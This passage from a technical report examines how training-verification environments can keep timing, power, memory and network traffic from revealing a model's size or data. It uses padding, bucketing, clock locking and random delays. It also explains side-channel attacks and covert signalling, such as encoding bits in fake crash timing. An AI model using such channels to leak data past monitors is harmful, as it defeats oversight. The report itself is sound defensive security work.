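The attack would be much harder to use against a verification job. The prover commits to the training batches in advance, so an observer can't choose the inputs, and most of the activation functions run on GPUs rather than in an SGX enclave. But Spielman and colleagues found similar branches throughout widely used machine-learning libraries. In Cankaya's design, small computers check the results of the fast chips. Any activation functions those small computers evaluate would need branch-free code that produces the same results as the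 original code.

### Checks that run to the end

The code that compares the results can leak information too. An ordinary comparison stops at the first difference, so its duration reveals where the difference was. Suppose the environment compares two 1.2-terabyte checkpoints at 10 gigabytes per second, which takes two minutes. A verdict that arrives after one minute places the first mismatch halfway through the file, which identifies the layer it is in. If the verifier can time the verdict to the nearest millisecond, it can distinguish 120,000 positions, or about 17 bits, when the verdict was supposed to reveal only one. A malicious device inside the environment could send those 17 bits deliberately by choosing which number to corrupt.

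A constant-time comparison reads everything and collects the differences as it goes. For two files with blocks a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, it calculates

$$D = (a_1 \oplus b_1) \lor (a_2 \oplus b_2) \lor \dots \lor (a_n \oplus b_n)$$

The operation ⊕ marks the bits in which two blocks differ, and ∨ keeps every mark made so far. The files match only if D is zero. This adds almost no running time when the prover is honest, because any comparison has to read both files to the end to establish that they match. The tolerance test of Choi and colleagues also uses every weight, since it adds up the differences before comparing the total with a threshold.

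The whole job should also run in constant time. In the procedure described earlier, a missing or altered record ends the job before training starts. The verifier would then receive a failure within minutes instead of after about 40 minutes, and could tell from this that the records were at fault. To hide the cause, the environment can continue with dummy data and report the failure at the usual time. This wastes about 340 chip-hours per failed job, which is acceptable if failures are rare.

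A series of jobs raises the same problem. If the verifier orders 300 checks and the environment stops at the first failure, the stopping point reveals up to 8.2 bits. Running all 300 and releasing one combined verdict avoids this leak. Cankaya allows a verdict to identify the suspicious data. If the parties want the verifier to know where a violation occurred, the verdict should state this explicitly, so that they can agree beforehand how much it discloses.

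An audit program that counts how often each token occurs normally keeps one counter per token, so the address of the counter it updates reveals the token. The program could instead update every counter for every token, but this would be very slow with a vocabulary of 128,000. Keeping the counters in on-chip memory, where the operator can't observe individual addresses, is probably more practical.

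### Identical instructions at different speeds

A program that follows all three rules can still take different amounts of time on different data, because the rules keep the number of clock cycles independent of the secrets, but the length of a cycle can change. ElAtali and colleagues call "constant-time" a misnomer partly for this reason.

Modern processors adjust their clock frequency to stay within power and temperature limits. Values that take more energy to process can push a chip to its power limit, so it slows its clock and the same instructions take longer. *Hertzbleed*, by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, showed that the data being processed can change the clock frequency of Intel and AMD processors within milliseconds. An attacker can therefore learn from timing what would otherwise require a power meter. According to the project's website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, even correctly written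 constant-time cryptographic code can leak to a remote observer.

The time and power needed to multiply matrices also depend on the values in them. *DGEMM performance is data-dependent* (Cornebize and Legrand, 2019) found that the contents of matrices significantly affected how fast CPUs multiplied them. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) measured power differences of up to 67 percent on an Nvidia A100 between products of the same size with different values. On Nvidia's newer B300, Tao and colleagues found that changing only the values altered the duration of dense products by up to 21 percent, and that of the grouped products used in mixture-of-experts layers by 16 to 39 percent.

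The power formula from the previous section shows roughly how this works. If a chip has reached its power limit P_max, its rate of operations F is

$$F = \frac{P_{\max} - P_0}{r}$$

where P₀ is the overhead and r is the energy per operation. Values that take 10 percent more energy per operation make the work take up to 10 percent longer. The real slowdown is usually smaller, because a slower clock also lets the chip lower its voltage, which reduces r.

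An observer of the example job would probably see much smaller differences than these tests found. Each step covers 8 million tokens, so the differences between individual documents should largely average out. A property shared by the whole batch would not average out, for example if one phase of training used only computer code.

Software can affect a chip's clock frequency as much as data does. *Chopper* (2025) compared two versions of the same method for sharding a model and found that the clock frequency was 20 to 25 percent higher with the newer one, at almost the same power draw, possibly because it used memory more predictably. An observer who calibrated on the wrong version could therefore misjudge the model's size by a similar amount. A very short calibration run could also mislead, since *FinGraV* (2024) found that the chip's firmware reduced the frequency after only the first few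 executions of a large matrix product.

### The price of a fixed clock

The prover can prevent this leak by locking the clock at a frequency low enough that no data brings the chip to its power limit. The slowdown depends on how far this is below the normal frequency. In a test that varied the size of grouped products, Tao and colleagues saw the B300's clock fall from 1,174 to 960 megahertz when the chip reached its power limit. If a prover had to lock the clock at 960 megahertz, arithmetic that normally ran at 1,174 megahertz would take 22 percent longer. The 40-minute job in the example would then take about 49 minutes, or somewhat less if the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or the network.

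The locked clock speed also has to be one that the worst chip in the group can sustain, since all 512 wait for the slowest one at every step. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), which measured H100s and H200s under different power limits, found notable differences between individual chips, though measurements on any one GPU varied by less than 5 percent. A prover would therefore need to test each chip or lock the clock low enough to leave a margin.

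Locking the chip's clock speed keeps running time from revealing the data, but an observer can still learn about the data by measuring power. The chip no longer slows down for values that take more power to process, so its power draw rises instead.

### Hardware and software that enforce the rules

ElAtali and colleagues built BLACKOUT, a system that makes a processor enforce the first two rules. The processor marks secret values in its registers, along with everything it calculates from them. If a program tries to branch on a marked value or use it as an address, the processor raises an error, so a mistake that would have silently leaked a secret stops the program instead. The prototype extends CHERI, a processor design that prevents programs from reading or writing outside their assigned memory.

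BLACKOUT was 1.5 percent slower than the CHERI processor it extends and 23.5 percent slower than a processor with neither CHERI nor BLACKOUT's protections. ElAtali and colleagues put the overhead of earlier designs at 8 to 35 percent in the best case and around a factor of ten in the worst. BLACKOUT's benchmarks were already data-oblivious, so its figures include the overhead of enforcement but not of rewriting programs. The prototype is a small processor on a programmable chip, not a GPU, so it would suit the simple computers that compare results better than the chips that re-run the training. It does not protect against someone who measures power.

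*Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) addresses GPUs in a commercial cloud. A program sends a GPU a series of small programs called kernels, and the cloud operator can time each one even if the data is encrypted. The paper demonstrates an attack on ResNet50, a network that classifies images. Using kernel times from an AMD GPU, the attacker could identify an image's class 78 percent of the time when there were two possible classes, and 42 percent of the time when there were four. Hunt and colleagues suspect that multiplications by zero caused the timing differences. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on Nvidia GPUs.

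The results for batches support the point about averaging. When all 32 images in a batch came from one of four classes, the attacker identified the class 65 percent of the time. When only a quarter came from the target class, accuracy fell to 29 percent, barely better than guessing.

Telekine moves the application to the customer's own computer, which sends encrypted commands to the GPU on a fixed schedule. For training, it sends 512 kernel launches every 15 milliseconds and transfers 1 megabyte in each direction every 30 milliseconds. If there is nothing to do, it sends empty commands and dummy data of the same size. Training three image models took 10 to 22 percent longer than on a local GPU. The fixed schedule accounted for 3 to 6 percentage points of this, and the rest came from encryption and the distance to the GPU. Short tasks slowed down far more, with a 0.14-second computation taking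 nearly eight times as long.

The design would need major changes for the example job. It routes data between GPUs through the customer's computer, and Hunt and colleagues left direct links for future work. Each chip in the example sends about 12 gigabytes per step to average the gradients. At 1 megabyte every 30 milliseconds, sending that much would take six minutes, whereas the step otherwise lasts 24 seconds.

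Telekine also lets the customer decide whether to hide the total running time. Hunt and colleagues considered this reasonable because total time revealed almost nothing about which image the network was processing. But an observer can use total time to estimate the size of a model.

### Leaks through power management and hardware counters

Two attacks on Intel processors show that hardware can reveal properties of a program's data that the program's running time does not. The first uses *power gating*, which switches off idle parts of a chip to save energy. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that AMX, the unit for matrix products in Intel's server processors, has five power states. Its state depends on how recently a program used it, and powering it back up can take up to 20,000 clock cycles. An attacker's program on the same core can therefore time its own AMX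 instruction to find out whether the victim's program has just used the unit.

An attacker who can detect when a model uses AMX learns something about the input if that use depends on the input. Some models stop early when their confidence score is high, which happens more often with text from their training data. For a transformer of this kind, an attacker using GATEBLEED could tell with 81 percent accuracy whether an input had been in the training data. The attack also identified the chosen expert in a mixture-of-experts model every time. Keeping AMX in one power state, or switching it off whenever the processor changes programs, prevents the attack but raises power consumption by up to 12 percent. A sealed environment that runs one job at a time also prevents it, because the attacker has no program on the same core.

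The second attack, *TRANSCOPE* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, 2026), works even on models that perform the same operations for every input. It reads the counters that Intel processors keep of internal events, such as memory accesses. Running times for familiar and unfamiliar text differed by at most 1.2 percent, but processing unfamiliar text used 2.6 to 4.5 percent more power on most sizes of BERT, an older language model. It also caused more page-table walks, in which the processor looks up where a piece of memory is located.

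The researchers trace the difference to token lookup. Common words tend to have low token numbers that are close together, so text made up of them uses a compact part of the lookup table, while rare words are scattered across it. On a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, the scattered lookups caused only about 20 extra page-table walks in 52 million clock cycles, far too few to affect the total time.

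A classifier using these counters separated medical grant abstracts from company emails with up to 98 percent accuracy. This is weaker evidence of a privacy leak than it may seem, because the tokeniser had learned its vocabulary from one of the two collections, and many of the other tests compared real text with random tokens. The attack recognises a type of text but does not prove that a particular document was in the training data. The attacker also runs the model on reference texts on its own machine, which the operator of an auditing environment could not do with the prover's model.

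Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest sorting the token numbers before the lookup, so that familiar and unfamiliar text use memory more similarly. Reading the whole table would remove the dependence on addresses completely. They also propose *constant-footprint execution*, in which a job has to match in memory accesses, use of the processor's internal units and energy, as well as running time.

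## Padding jobs to fixed budgets of time, memory and traffic

*Padding* means adding idle time, dummy work or dummy data so that jobs of different sizes look alike. The prover and verifier agree on a fixed budget of time, memory and traffic for each class of jobs, and every job in the class appears to use the full budget. An observer can then tell which class a job belongs to, but not how large it is within that class.

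### From agreed sizes to a timed verdict

For the running example, the procedure could go like this:

1. The parties agree on the range of jobs they want to make possible, such as 100 steps of any model from 10 billion to 10 trillion parameters, with batches of up to 8 million tokens.
2. They divide the range into classes and set a budget for each. A class for models of 80 to 160 billion parameters would get 64 minutes on 512 H100s. The prover names the class of its model once.
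3. The environment reserves all the chips, memory and network capacity in the budget for the full 64 minutes. The prover adds dummy data to its checkpoint until it is as long as the largest checkpoint in the class.
4. The chips run the job, which takes 40 minutes.
5. The environment fills the other 24 minutes.
6. At the deadline, a gateway sends the verdict in a message of fixed length, whether the job passed, failed or crashed.

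The verifier starts timing when it sends the challenge, so the time budget must also cover how long the prover takes to find and load its records.

In Cankaya's design, the prover controls the gateway. The gateway converts the outgoing light signal into an electrical one and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself, and it can hold the message until the agreed moment. A splitter returns a copy to the device that produced the verdict, so the verifier's side can check that the prover changed nothing. Cock, Ge and colleagues had earlier tested scheduled release, among other defences, in 2,000 hours of timing measurements on seL4, an operating-system kernel.

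If the parties prefer random release times, neither side should choose them, because a chosen delay can carry a message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) solve a similar problem with a coin-flip protocol in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Each side's device commits to a number, both devices reveal their numbers, and the two are combined into one that neither side could have predicted.

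How the environment fills the remaining time depends on who is watching. An outside verifier sees only when the verdict arrives, so the chips can start another job after 40 minutes, and padding delays the verdict without using computing time. A cluster operator or someone reading the power meter would notice the early finish. Hiding it from them requires keeping the chips reserved and running dummy work that draws a realistic amount of power.

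The overhead of padding falls further if the verifier can wait longer. The 300 jobs in the example take 198 hours, but the environment could release one combined verdict after 30 days. The same chips could check a model of up to about 360 billion parameters in that time, so the verifier would learn only that the model is no larger than that.

### The price of each bit

With m classes, an observer who sees a job's class learns at most log₂ m bits. Fewer classes therefore leak less, but they are wider and need more padding.

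Suppose the largest job is 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and sizes are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so that a job is as likely to be between 10 and 20 units as between 20 and 40. The top of each class is r times its bottom. A job of size s, in a class that runs from a to ra, becomes ra/s times as long. The average over the class is

$$\frac{1}{\ln r}\int_a^{ra} \frac{ra}{s}\,\frac{ds}{s} = \frac{r-1}{\ln r}$$

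| Ratio r | Classes | Leakage | Average job | Total computing | The 40-minute job becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 73 | 6.2 bits | 5% longer | 5% more | 43 minutes |
| 2 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 44% longer | 39% more | 64 minutes |
| 4 | 5 | 2.3 bits | 116% longer | 85% more | 64 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 bits | 145 times as long | 6.9 times as much | 67 hours |

The two overhead columns differ because padding lengthens small jobs the most. With a single class, even a 4-minute job takes 67 hours, and running time grows by an average factor of 145 per job. Total computing grows only by a factor of r ln r/(r − 1), or 6.9, because the largest jobs already account for most of it. The average matters to a developer with a small model, and the total matters to whoever pays for an environment that many developers share.

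Removing one bit means halving the number of classes, which squares r. The first few bits add relatively little running time. Going from 73 classes to 10 removes almost three bits and makes the average job 37 percent longer, while going from 10 to 5 removes one more bit and makes it another 50 percent longer.

The number of bits is an upper limit, and how much an observer actually learns depends on what they already believed. Someone who already assumed that the model had between 80 and 160 billion parameters learns nothing from the class in the example, but a competitor who thought it had either 150 or 170 billion can now rule out 170 billion.

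Leaks from different resources can also add up. If the prover separately picks one of ten classes for each of time, memory and traffic, an observer of all three could learn about 10 bits. The parties should therefore define each class by its time, memory and traffic budgets together, so that the prover makes only one choice.

### Why sampling keeps time padding affordable

Padding verification jobs is practical because they re-run only a sample of the training steps, whereas padding a whole training run to four times its length would be far too expensive. Verification compute, as a share of training compute, is the sampled fraction multiplied by the padding factor. Re-running 1,000 of the example's 1.25 million steps takes 0.08 percent of the training compute. Padding these jobs fourfold raises this to 0.32 percent, or about 1 percent if three clusters each repeat the work. Padding by a factor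 of 145 would raise it to about 12 percent for a single cluster.

Cankaya calculates that if 1,000 checks of one step each all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.30 percent of the records are false. The running example uses longer checks, so padding them fourfold raises the compute used for checking from 2.4 to 9.6 percent of the training compute.

Short checks create extra work for the prover, which has to supply the weights as they were just before the sampled step. Jin and colleagues let a provider save checkpoints rarely and regenerate the missing ones from the last saved copy, which requires software that reproduces the original result exactly. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, the prover would repeat about 50 steps for each sampled one, or 4 percent of the training run in total. It can do this on its own machines without padding, but the deadline has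 to allow for the worst case of 99 steps, or the delay would reveal how long the steps take.

### Memory for the largest model

Re-running only a sample of the training steps does not reduce the memory needed, because re-running one step takes as much memory as re-running a million. The verification hardware must also be large enough for the largest permitted model, even if nobody ever submits one that size.

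At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of 10 trillion parameters needs 160 terabytes of memory, or 2,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The model in the running example needs 20 chips. If a single class covered both models, the environment would need 2,000 chips, a hundred times as many as the example model can fill. Three redundant clusters would then take 6,000 chips in 750 servers, far more than Cankaya's three racks could hold.

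Classes help here because only provers with the largest models need the largest machines. The five classes below use a ratio of 4, with batches of 8 million tokens and 40 percent utilisation. The chip counts leave no room for activations, so real counts would be higher.

| Parameters, up to | Memory | Chips needed to hold the model | Checkpoint | Chip-hours for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 0.64 TB | 8 | 0.48 TB | 140 |
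| 160 billion | 2.6 TB | 32 | 1.9 TB | 550 |
| 640 billion | 10 TB | 128 | 7.7 TB | 2,200 |
| 2.6 trillion | 41 TB | 512 | 31 TB | 8,700 |
| 10.2 trillion | 164 TB | 2,048 | 123 TB | 35,000 |

The parties can also lower the ceiling. If they agree that no model covered by the agreement will exceed 1 trillion parameters, 200 chips are enough to hold the largest. They may easily accept such a ceiling if the agreement also limits the size of training runs.

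If the operator can see how much of the reserved memory a job uses, the software should claim all of it at the start and fill the unused part with random data. Cankaya describes a similar procedure for proving that a machine holds no hidden data, in which the verifier fills the memory with random noise and then asks for random samples of it. He estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of servers, and hours if it includes their disks. The time depends on the capacity of the hardware, so it reveals nothing about the job, but repeating the procedure after every job would add a lot to a 64-minute budget.

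### Lengths and rates of traffic

Padding a file is straightforward. In the class for models with up to 160 billion parameters, the prover adds dummy data to its 1.2-terabyte checkpoint to bring it to 1.9 terabytes. It then encrypts the file, so an observer can't tell the dummy data from the rest.

*Padmé*, a rule for padding encrypted files, adds far less. It rounds the length up to a number with few significant binary digits. For a file of L bytes, with E = ⌊log₂ L⌋, the new length is the next multiple of

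$$2^{\,E - \lfloor \log_2 E \rfloor - 1}$$

For the example's checkpoint, E is 40 and the multiple is 2³⁴ bytes, or 17 gigabytes, so padding adds at most 1.4 percent. This works well for a large collection of files in which the exact length would identify a file. It does little to hide the parameter count, which an observer could still estimate to within 1.4 percent. Checkpoint lengths spanning a factor of 1,000 would fall into about 640 groups, which leaks 9.3 bits, more than any row of the cost table above.

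Traffic that continues throughout a job needs a fixed rate as well as a fixed total. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the link between a data centre and the outside world, to stop a dishonest prover from smuggling out results. It collects packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule. With buffering alone, the sender can still leak information by varying how many packets it puts into each window. On a link of 100 gigabits per second, a 10-millisecond window holds up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so the packet count can carry 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits per second. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more.

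Cankaya and colleagues propose to fix both the number of packets per connection in each window and the order of the connections. Opening and closing connections could still leak information, so a padded verification job should open all its connections before it starts and keep them open until the deadline. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but other groups have built devices that do parts of the task at full network speed.

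A prover who distrusts the cluster's operator also has to hide the traffic between machines. A chip's memory helps by limiting how much gradient data the chip can hold. With plain data parallelism, an 80-gigabyte chip has room for at most 5 billion parameters, so it sends no more than about 20 gigabytes per step to average gradients, however large the whole model is. Each chip in the example sends 12 gigabytes per step.

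Suppose every chip constantly sends 5 gigabytes per second, a tenth of its network speed, and fills the gaps with dummy data. Averaging the gradients at that rate takes 2.3 seconds instead of a quarter of a second, which makes the 24-second step about 9 percent longer. The operator no longer sees a burst at the end of each step, so it can't count or time the steps from the network traffic. Tensor parallelism would be far harder to hide, because dummy data would have to keep traffic on the links inside each server above 100 gigabytes per second.

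### What a series of jobs reveals

Cryptographers know the use of time classes as *bucketing*. The system may take any amount of time internally, but it releases results only at a few set times. Köpf and Dürmuth (2009), in *A Provably Secure And Efficient Countermeasure Against Timing Attacks*, proved a limit on what an attacker can learn about a secret key from n measurements. If O is the set of possible observations, the leak is at most

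$$|O| \log_2 (n+1) \text{ bits}$$

The limit applies to an attacker who doesn't know which messages the system was processing. Such an attacker can learn only from how often each release time occurred. With n measurements and |O| possible release times, each count is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1) to the power of |O| combinations. For 300 measurements and 10 release times, the limit is 82 bits, compared with almost 1,000 if every measurement could reveal a new 3.3 bits.

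Köpf and Dürmuth also give algorithms that choose the release times. The algorithms can find the set of times with the smallest slowdown for a given limit on leakage, or the set that leaks least for a given limit on slowdown. They are useful when job sizes are not spread evenly and classes with a constant ratio are no longer the best choice.

Unlike this attacker, a verifier of AI training knows which segment of the run each job covers. If every segment had its own class, the verifier could use the order of the classes as well as their counts and see, for example, when the prover doubled the batch size. The prover should therefore choose one class per model, large enough for the most demanding segment. The jobs then leak 3.3 bits in total, whether there are 300 or 3,000 of them.

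The drawback is that the prover cannot take this information back once the verifier knows the class, and the next model's class will show roughly how much the prover has scaled up. A single class can also be wasteful. If every segment had the same number of tokens, a class large enough for Beam's slow longest-context phase would leave most jobs idle for more than half their time. A prover might prefer to declare the phases openly and set a class for each.

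Bucketing can fail to hide the time per step if the verifier chooses the size of the job. Suppose the environment assigns each job to a class by its total running time, and the verifier may ask for any number of steps. At 24 seconds per step, a job of 160 steps takes exactly 64 minutes, while a job of 161 steps moves to the next class and is padded to 128. The verifier can find this threshold by trying 150 steps, then 175 and so on, halving the interval each time. Each job reveals only which of two classes it fell into, but after about seven jobs the verifier knows the time per step to within 1 percent.

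The parties can avoid this by fixing the number of steps or by making the budget proportional to it. In the example, the class would allow 38 seconds per step, and the environment would multiply this by the number of steps the verifier requests. The release time then depends only on the class and a number the verifier already knows.

Proportional budgets resemble *predictive mitigation*, a form of padding that doesn't need a list of classes in advance. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, wrap a system in a mitigator that predicts when outputs will be ready and delays them to match the prediction. This limits how much information their timing carries. The limit can be as low as desired, but lower limits slow the system more. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, extended the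 method to servers with many clients and showed that predictions can use any public information. For a verification job, this would include the number of steps and the type of chip.

A simple version might first predict 15 minutes and double the prediction after each miss. The example job would miss the predictions of 15 and 30 minutes and meet the prediction of 60. All later jobs would then take 60 minutes. The verifier learns that the job needs between 30 and 60 minutes, about as much as it learns from classes with a ratio of 2. Nobody has to agree on a maximum, but a much later miss, perhaps caused by a hardware fault, reveals something new and slows down every job after it.

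Cryptographic systems can get stronger guarantees by combining bucketing with *blinding*, which randomly scrambles each message before applying the secret key to it. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) showed that a public-key system with a standard level of security keeps that security under timing attacks if it uses both. Blinding has no obvious counterpart here, because a job would need the same number of operations even if the prover scrambled its data.

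### Random delays and timing privacy

Adding a random delay, unlike padding, doesn't require the environment to plan for the largest job, but an observer can average out the delays over many jobs. If the delay has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n jobs has an error of only σ/√n.

Suppose the environment delays each verdict in the example by a random time between 0 and 70 minutes. The timing of one verdict reveals little about the job's duration, since the delay has a standard deviation of 20 minutes. But after 300 jobs, the verifier can subtract the known average delay of 35 minutes from the average time and find the duration to within about 1.2 minutes, or 3 percent. The fastest job gives a better estimate, since its delay will typically be around 14 seconds. Padding to 64 minutes adds just 24 minutes to each job, and observing more jobs doesn't weaken its protection.

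Random delay does have a use where the difference to be hidden is small. Ratliff and Vadhan (2024), in *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks*, start from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees. They argue that giving every job the same running time is more than this standard requires, and often very slow. It is enough if two datasets that differ in one record produce similar running times. If T and T′ are the running times on two such datasets, then for every set S of possible times and every output y,

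$$\Pr[T \in S \mid y] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[T' \in S \mid y] + \delta$$

If ε is small, each running time is about as likely with one dataset as with the other, and δ allows for rare exceptions.

The condition applies separately to each output. An earlier definition treated the output and the running time as a pair, which allowed a program to return a special output with probability δ and encode its entire input in the running time whenever it did so. This matters for verification because a failed check is a rare output of this kind, and its timing needs as much protection as that of a passed check.

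Ratliff and Vadhan also calculate how much delay is necessary. Let Δ be the largest difference in running time that one record can cause. The delay follows a bell-like distribution with sharply falling exponential sides, cut off at zero because nobody can deliver a result before it exists. Rearranging their formula for δ gives an average delay of about

$$\mu = \Delta \left(1 + \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

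With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the average delay is 15.5 times Δ. If one document can change the duration of the example job by a second, an average delay of 15.5 seconds hides whether the document was in the batches and adds less than 1 percent to the job's duration. The guarantee weakens with each job that includes the document, but a document used only once in training appears in only one segment.

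Random delays are impractical for hiding a model's size. The shortest and longest jobs in the agreed range take 4 minutes and 67 hours, so Δ is almost 67 hours, and the average delay would be 43 days. Padding every job to the length of the longest takes 67 hours and leaks nothing. A prover could sensibly combine the two methods, using padding to hide the size and a small random delay to hide any differences that constant-time execution failed to remove.

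A later paper, *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2025), explains why random delay seems unable to reduce δ to zero. A delay can only make a job longer, so a very early result always rules out the slower of the two datasets being compared. Padding jobs to a public maximum running time achieves δ = 0.

If there is no public maximum, the program can first make a private estimate of the dataset's size by asking whether it exceeds a threshold and doubling the threshold until the answer is no. Noise in the answers protects the true size. The program then cuts the dataset down to the estimated size and pads its running time to match. Some chance of a useless result is provably unavoidable in this case. To look the same on all datasets, the program must sometimes finish as quickly on a long dataset as it would on an empty one, which leaves too little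 time to read the long one. In a verification job, cutting the data could hide a violation or make an honest prover fail, so the parties have good reason to agree on a maximum size at the outset.

These guarantees hold for idealised computers. Ratliff and Vadhan assume that every instruction takes the same time. They added their method to OpenDP, a software library for differential privacy, only to show that it fits the library's framework, and this implementation does not protect against someone who measures physical time. *MammothDP* (2026), which describes a private method of training decision trees on trusted hardware, also proves its timing privacy in an idealised model.

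### Overruns and retries

If a job doesn't finish within its budget and the environment extends the deadline, the verifier learns that the job was close to the limit of its class. If the environment reports a failure instead, an honest prover looks guilty.

The budget therefore needs a margin. The 64 minutes in the example assume 40 percent utilisation, but a model at the top of the class that reached only 30 percent would need 85 minutes. Random variation in running time makes jobs near the limit particularly risky. If a job overran one time in ten, the verifier could estimate from that rate how far the job is from the limit. Researchers first studied bucketing for systems in which a given input always takes the same time, and *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior* (2018) examined systems in which the time varies. The environment should assign the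 class from the declared number of operations, with room to spare, and never from a measured running time.

Hardware faults are harder to budget for, because a crashed job may have to start again. Doubling every job's time budget would leave room for one full retry, but it would also double the total scheduled time. Sharing a reserve among many jobs adds much less. At the fault rate of Beam's training, about four of the 300 jobs in the example would crash. If the environment schedules time for 310 jobs and releases a single verdict at the end, the reserve adds 3.3 percent to the scheduled time and would run out roughly once in 800 such series, if faults are independent. The verifier can't see how many of the ten spare slots the environment used.

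The timing of a failure can reveal more than the fact that it happened. Cankaya and colleagues consider a prover that fakes hardware faults to send messages out of a data centre. By choosing where to break off a response of up to 8,000 tokens, it can send 13 bits each time. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine failures a day, so the prover could send roughly a kilobit per day with fake faults that pass as genuine ones. In the auditing environment, a verifier's device could use the same method in the opposite direction. If the gateway reported crashes immediately, the device could send almost 12 bits by choosing in which of the 3,840 seconds of a 64-minute budget to crash. If the gateway instead held every report until the deadline, the device could signal only whether the job crashed.

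### Splitting a job into equal pieces

Jobs still need padding when they are divided into pieces of the same size. Each piece takes the same time and memory, but larger models need more pieces, and an observer can count them. If each piece contains 10¹⁸ operations, the 100-step segment in the example has 480 pieces, and counting them reveals the total number of operations to within about 0.2 percent. This is more accurate than timing the undivided job, which would require the observer to guess the utilisation.

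It also matters how the environment measures a piece. Jin and colleagues divide training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. With L layers and T steps in total, and blocks of B_L layers and B_S steps, the number of blocks is

$$\left\lceil \frac{L}{B_L} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{T}{B_S} \right\rceil$$

Blocks with the same number of layers and steps still differ in size if they come from models with different layer sizes. When Jin and colleagues checked blocks of two layers and four steps, a block of Qwen3-14B took 29.8 seconds and one of Llama-3.1-8B took 21.0 seconds. To look alike, blocks need equal amounts of arithmetic and data, with padding added to any that fall short.

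Splitting is most useful when combined with sampling. If the environment checks a fixed number of randomly chosen pieces, the observer sees the same number of checks for every model. The environment also needs only enough memory for one piece, so it doesn't need the 2,000 chips that the largest model would otherwise require.

This requires the prover to keep extra records. To check a block of layers on its own, the environment needs the activations and gradients at the block's boundaries. If the example model's 84 layers form 21 blocks, there are 22 boundaries, each with 320 gigabytes of this data per step. The total is 7 terabytes per step and almost 9 million terabytes for the whole run, so the prover could keep only hashes and would have to regenerate the data for the pieces the verifier selects. Recording and hashing also slow down training. For Qwen3-14B, Jin and colleagues measured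 an overhead of 28 percent with small blocks and 11 percent with larger ones.

A fixed number of checks also gives less assurance for larger models. A prover who falsifies one block of layers in 1 percent of the example's segments corrupts only one piece in 2,100. The verifier would need about 6,300 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching this, compared with 300 checks of whole segments. Each check is 21 times smaller, so the total computation stays the same. But a model with more pieces needs more checks, and if the number of checks depends on the model's size, it will again reveal that size. The parties would have to use the number needed for the largest permitted model on every model, which would take as much computing time as padding all jobs to a single class.

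For some claims, the verifier can avoid that overhead. Jin and colleagues point out that a verifier can catch a provider who trained on poisoned data at the block that takes in the training data, since that is where the declared data and the recorded results don't match. To check only whether the prover used the declared data, the verifier can sample these first blocks, and the number it needs doesn't grow with the number of layers.

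## Flattening power draw without spoiling compute accounting

If the chips sit idle once the real work is done, a power meter can still reveal how long a padded job's real work took. In the running example, the draw would fall from about 307 kilowatts to about 51 kilowatts (100 watts per chip) after 40 minutes, 24 minutes before the verdict goes out.

The prover could fill the last 24 minutes with more training steps on dummy batches. That would hide when the real work ends, but the power would still rise and fall once per step, and the step time alone gives the product of the parameter count N and the batch size B. To hide the model's size from anyone reading a power meter, the prover has to hide when the work ends, how long each step takes and the total energy used.

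### The cost of filling the gaps

The simplest way to conceal all of these is to hold power at the level of the busiest phase until the deadline. Suppose computing takes up a fraction d of each step, and power during the rest of the step is a fraction q of the computing level, both measured above the static overhead. Filling the gaps then raises the energy above overhead by

$$\frac{(1-d)(1-q)}{d + (1-d)\,q}$$

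If chips compute for 70 percent of each step and communicate for the rest at 70 percent of full power, mean power is 91 percent of the peak, and filling the gaps takes about 10 percent more energy. The increase is larger if the chips go idle while they communicate. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that an H100 computes for 80 percent of each step at 700 watts and drops to about 100 watts for the rest. With those figures, filling the gaps increases the energy used above the 100-watt baseline by 25 percent.

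Most of the extra energy is used after the job has ended. With the 70 percent figures, which are pessimistic for the example, filling the gaps during the 40 minutes of work takes 17 kilowatt-hours. Running dummy work at the same level for the other 24 minutes takes 133 kilowatt-hours, compared with 20 if the chips were idle. The padded job therefore uses 355 kilowatt-hours instead of 225, which adds $13 at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Reserving 512 chips for the extra 24 minutes costs about $410 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, so a prover who has already accepted the time padding has little reason to save on electricity.

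Every job in a budget class has to draw the same constant power. If each job were held constant at its own peak, the level would differ between models, and an observer could measure the difference.

### Dummy arithmetic and power floors

Most measurements of the overhead of flattening power draw come from engineers trying to protect the electricity grid. When tens of thousands of chips train one model, their power draw swings together by tens of megawatts, which can damage generators. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) compares several remedies developed at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia.

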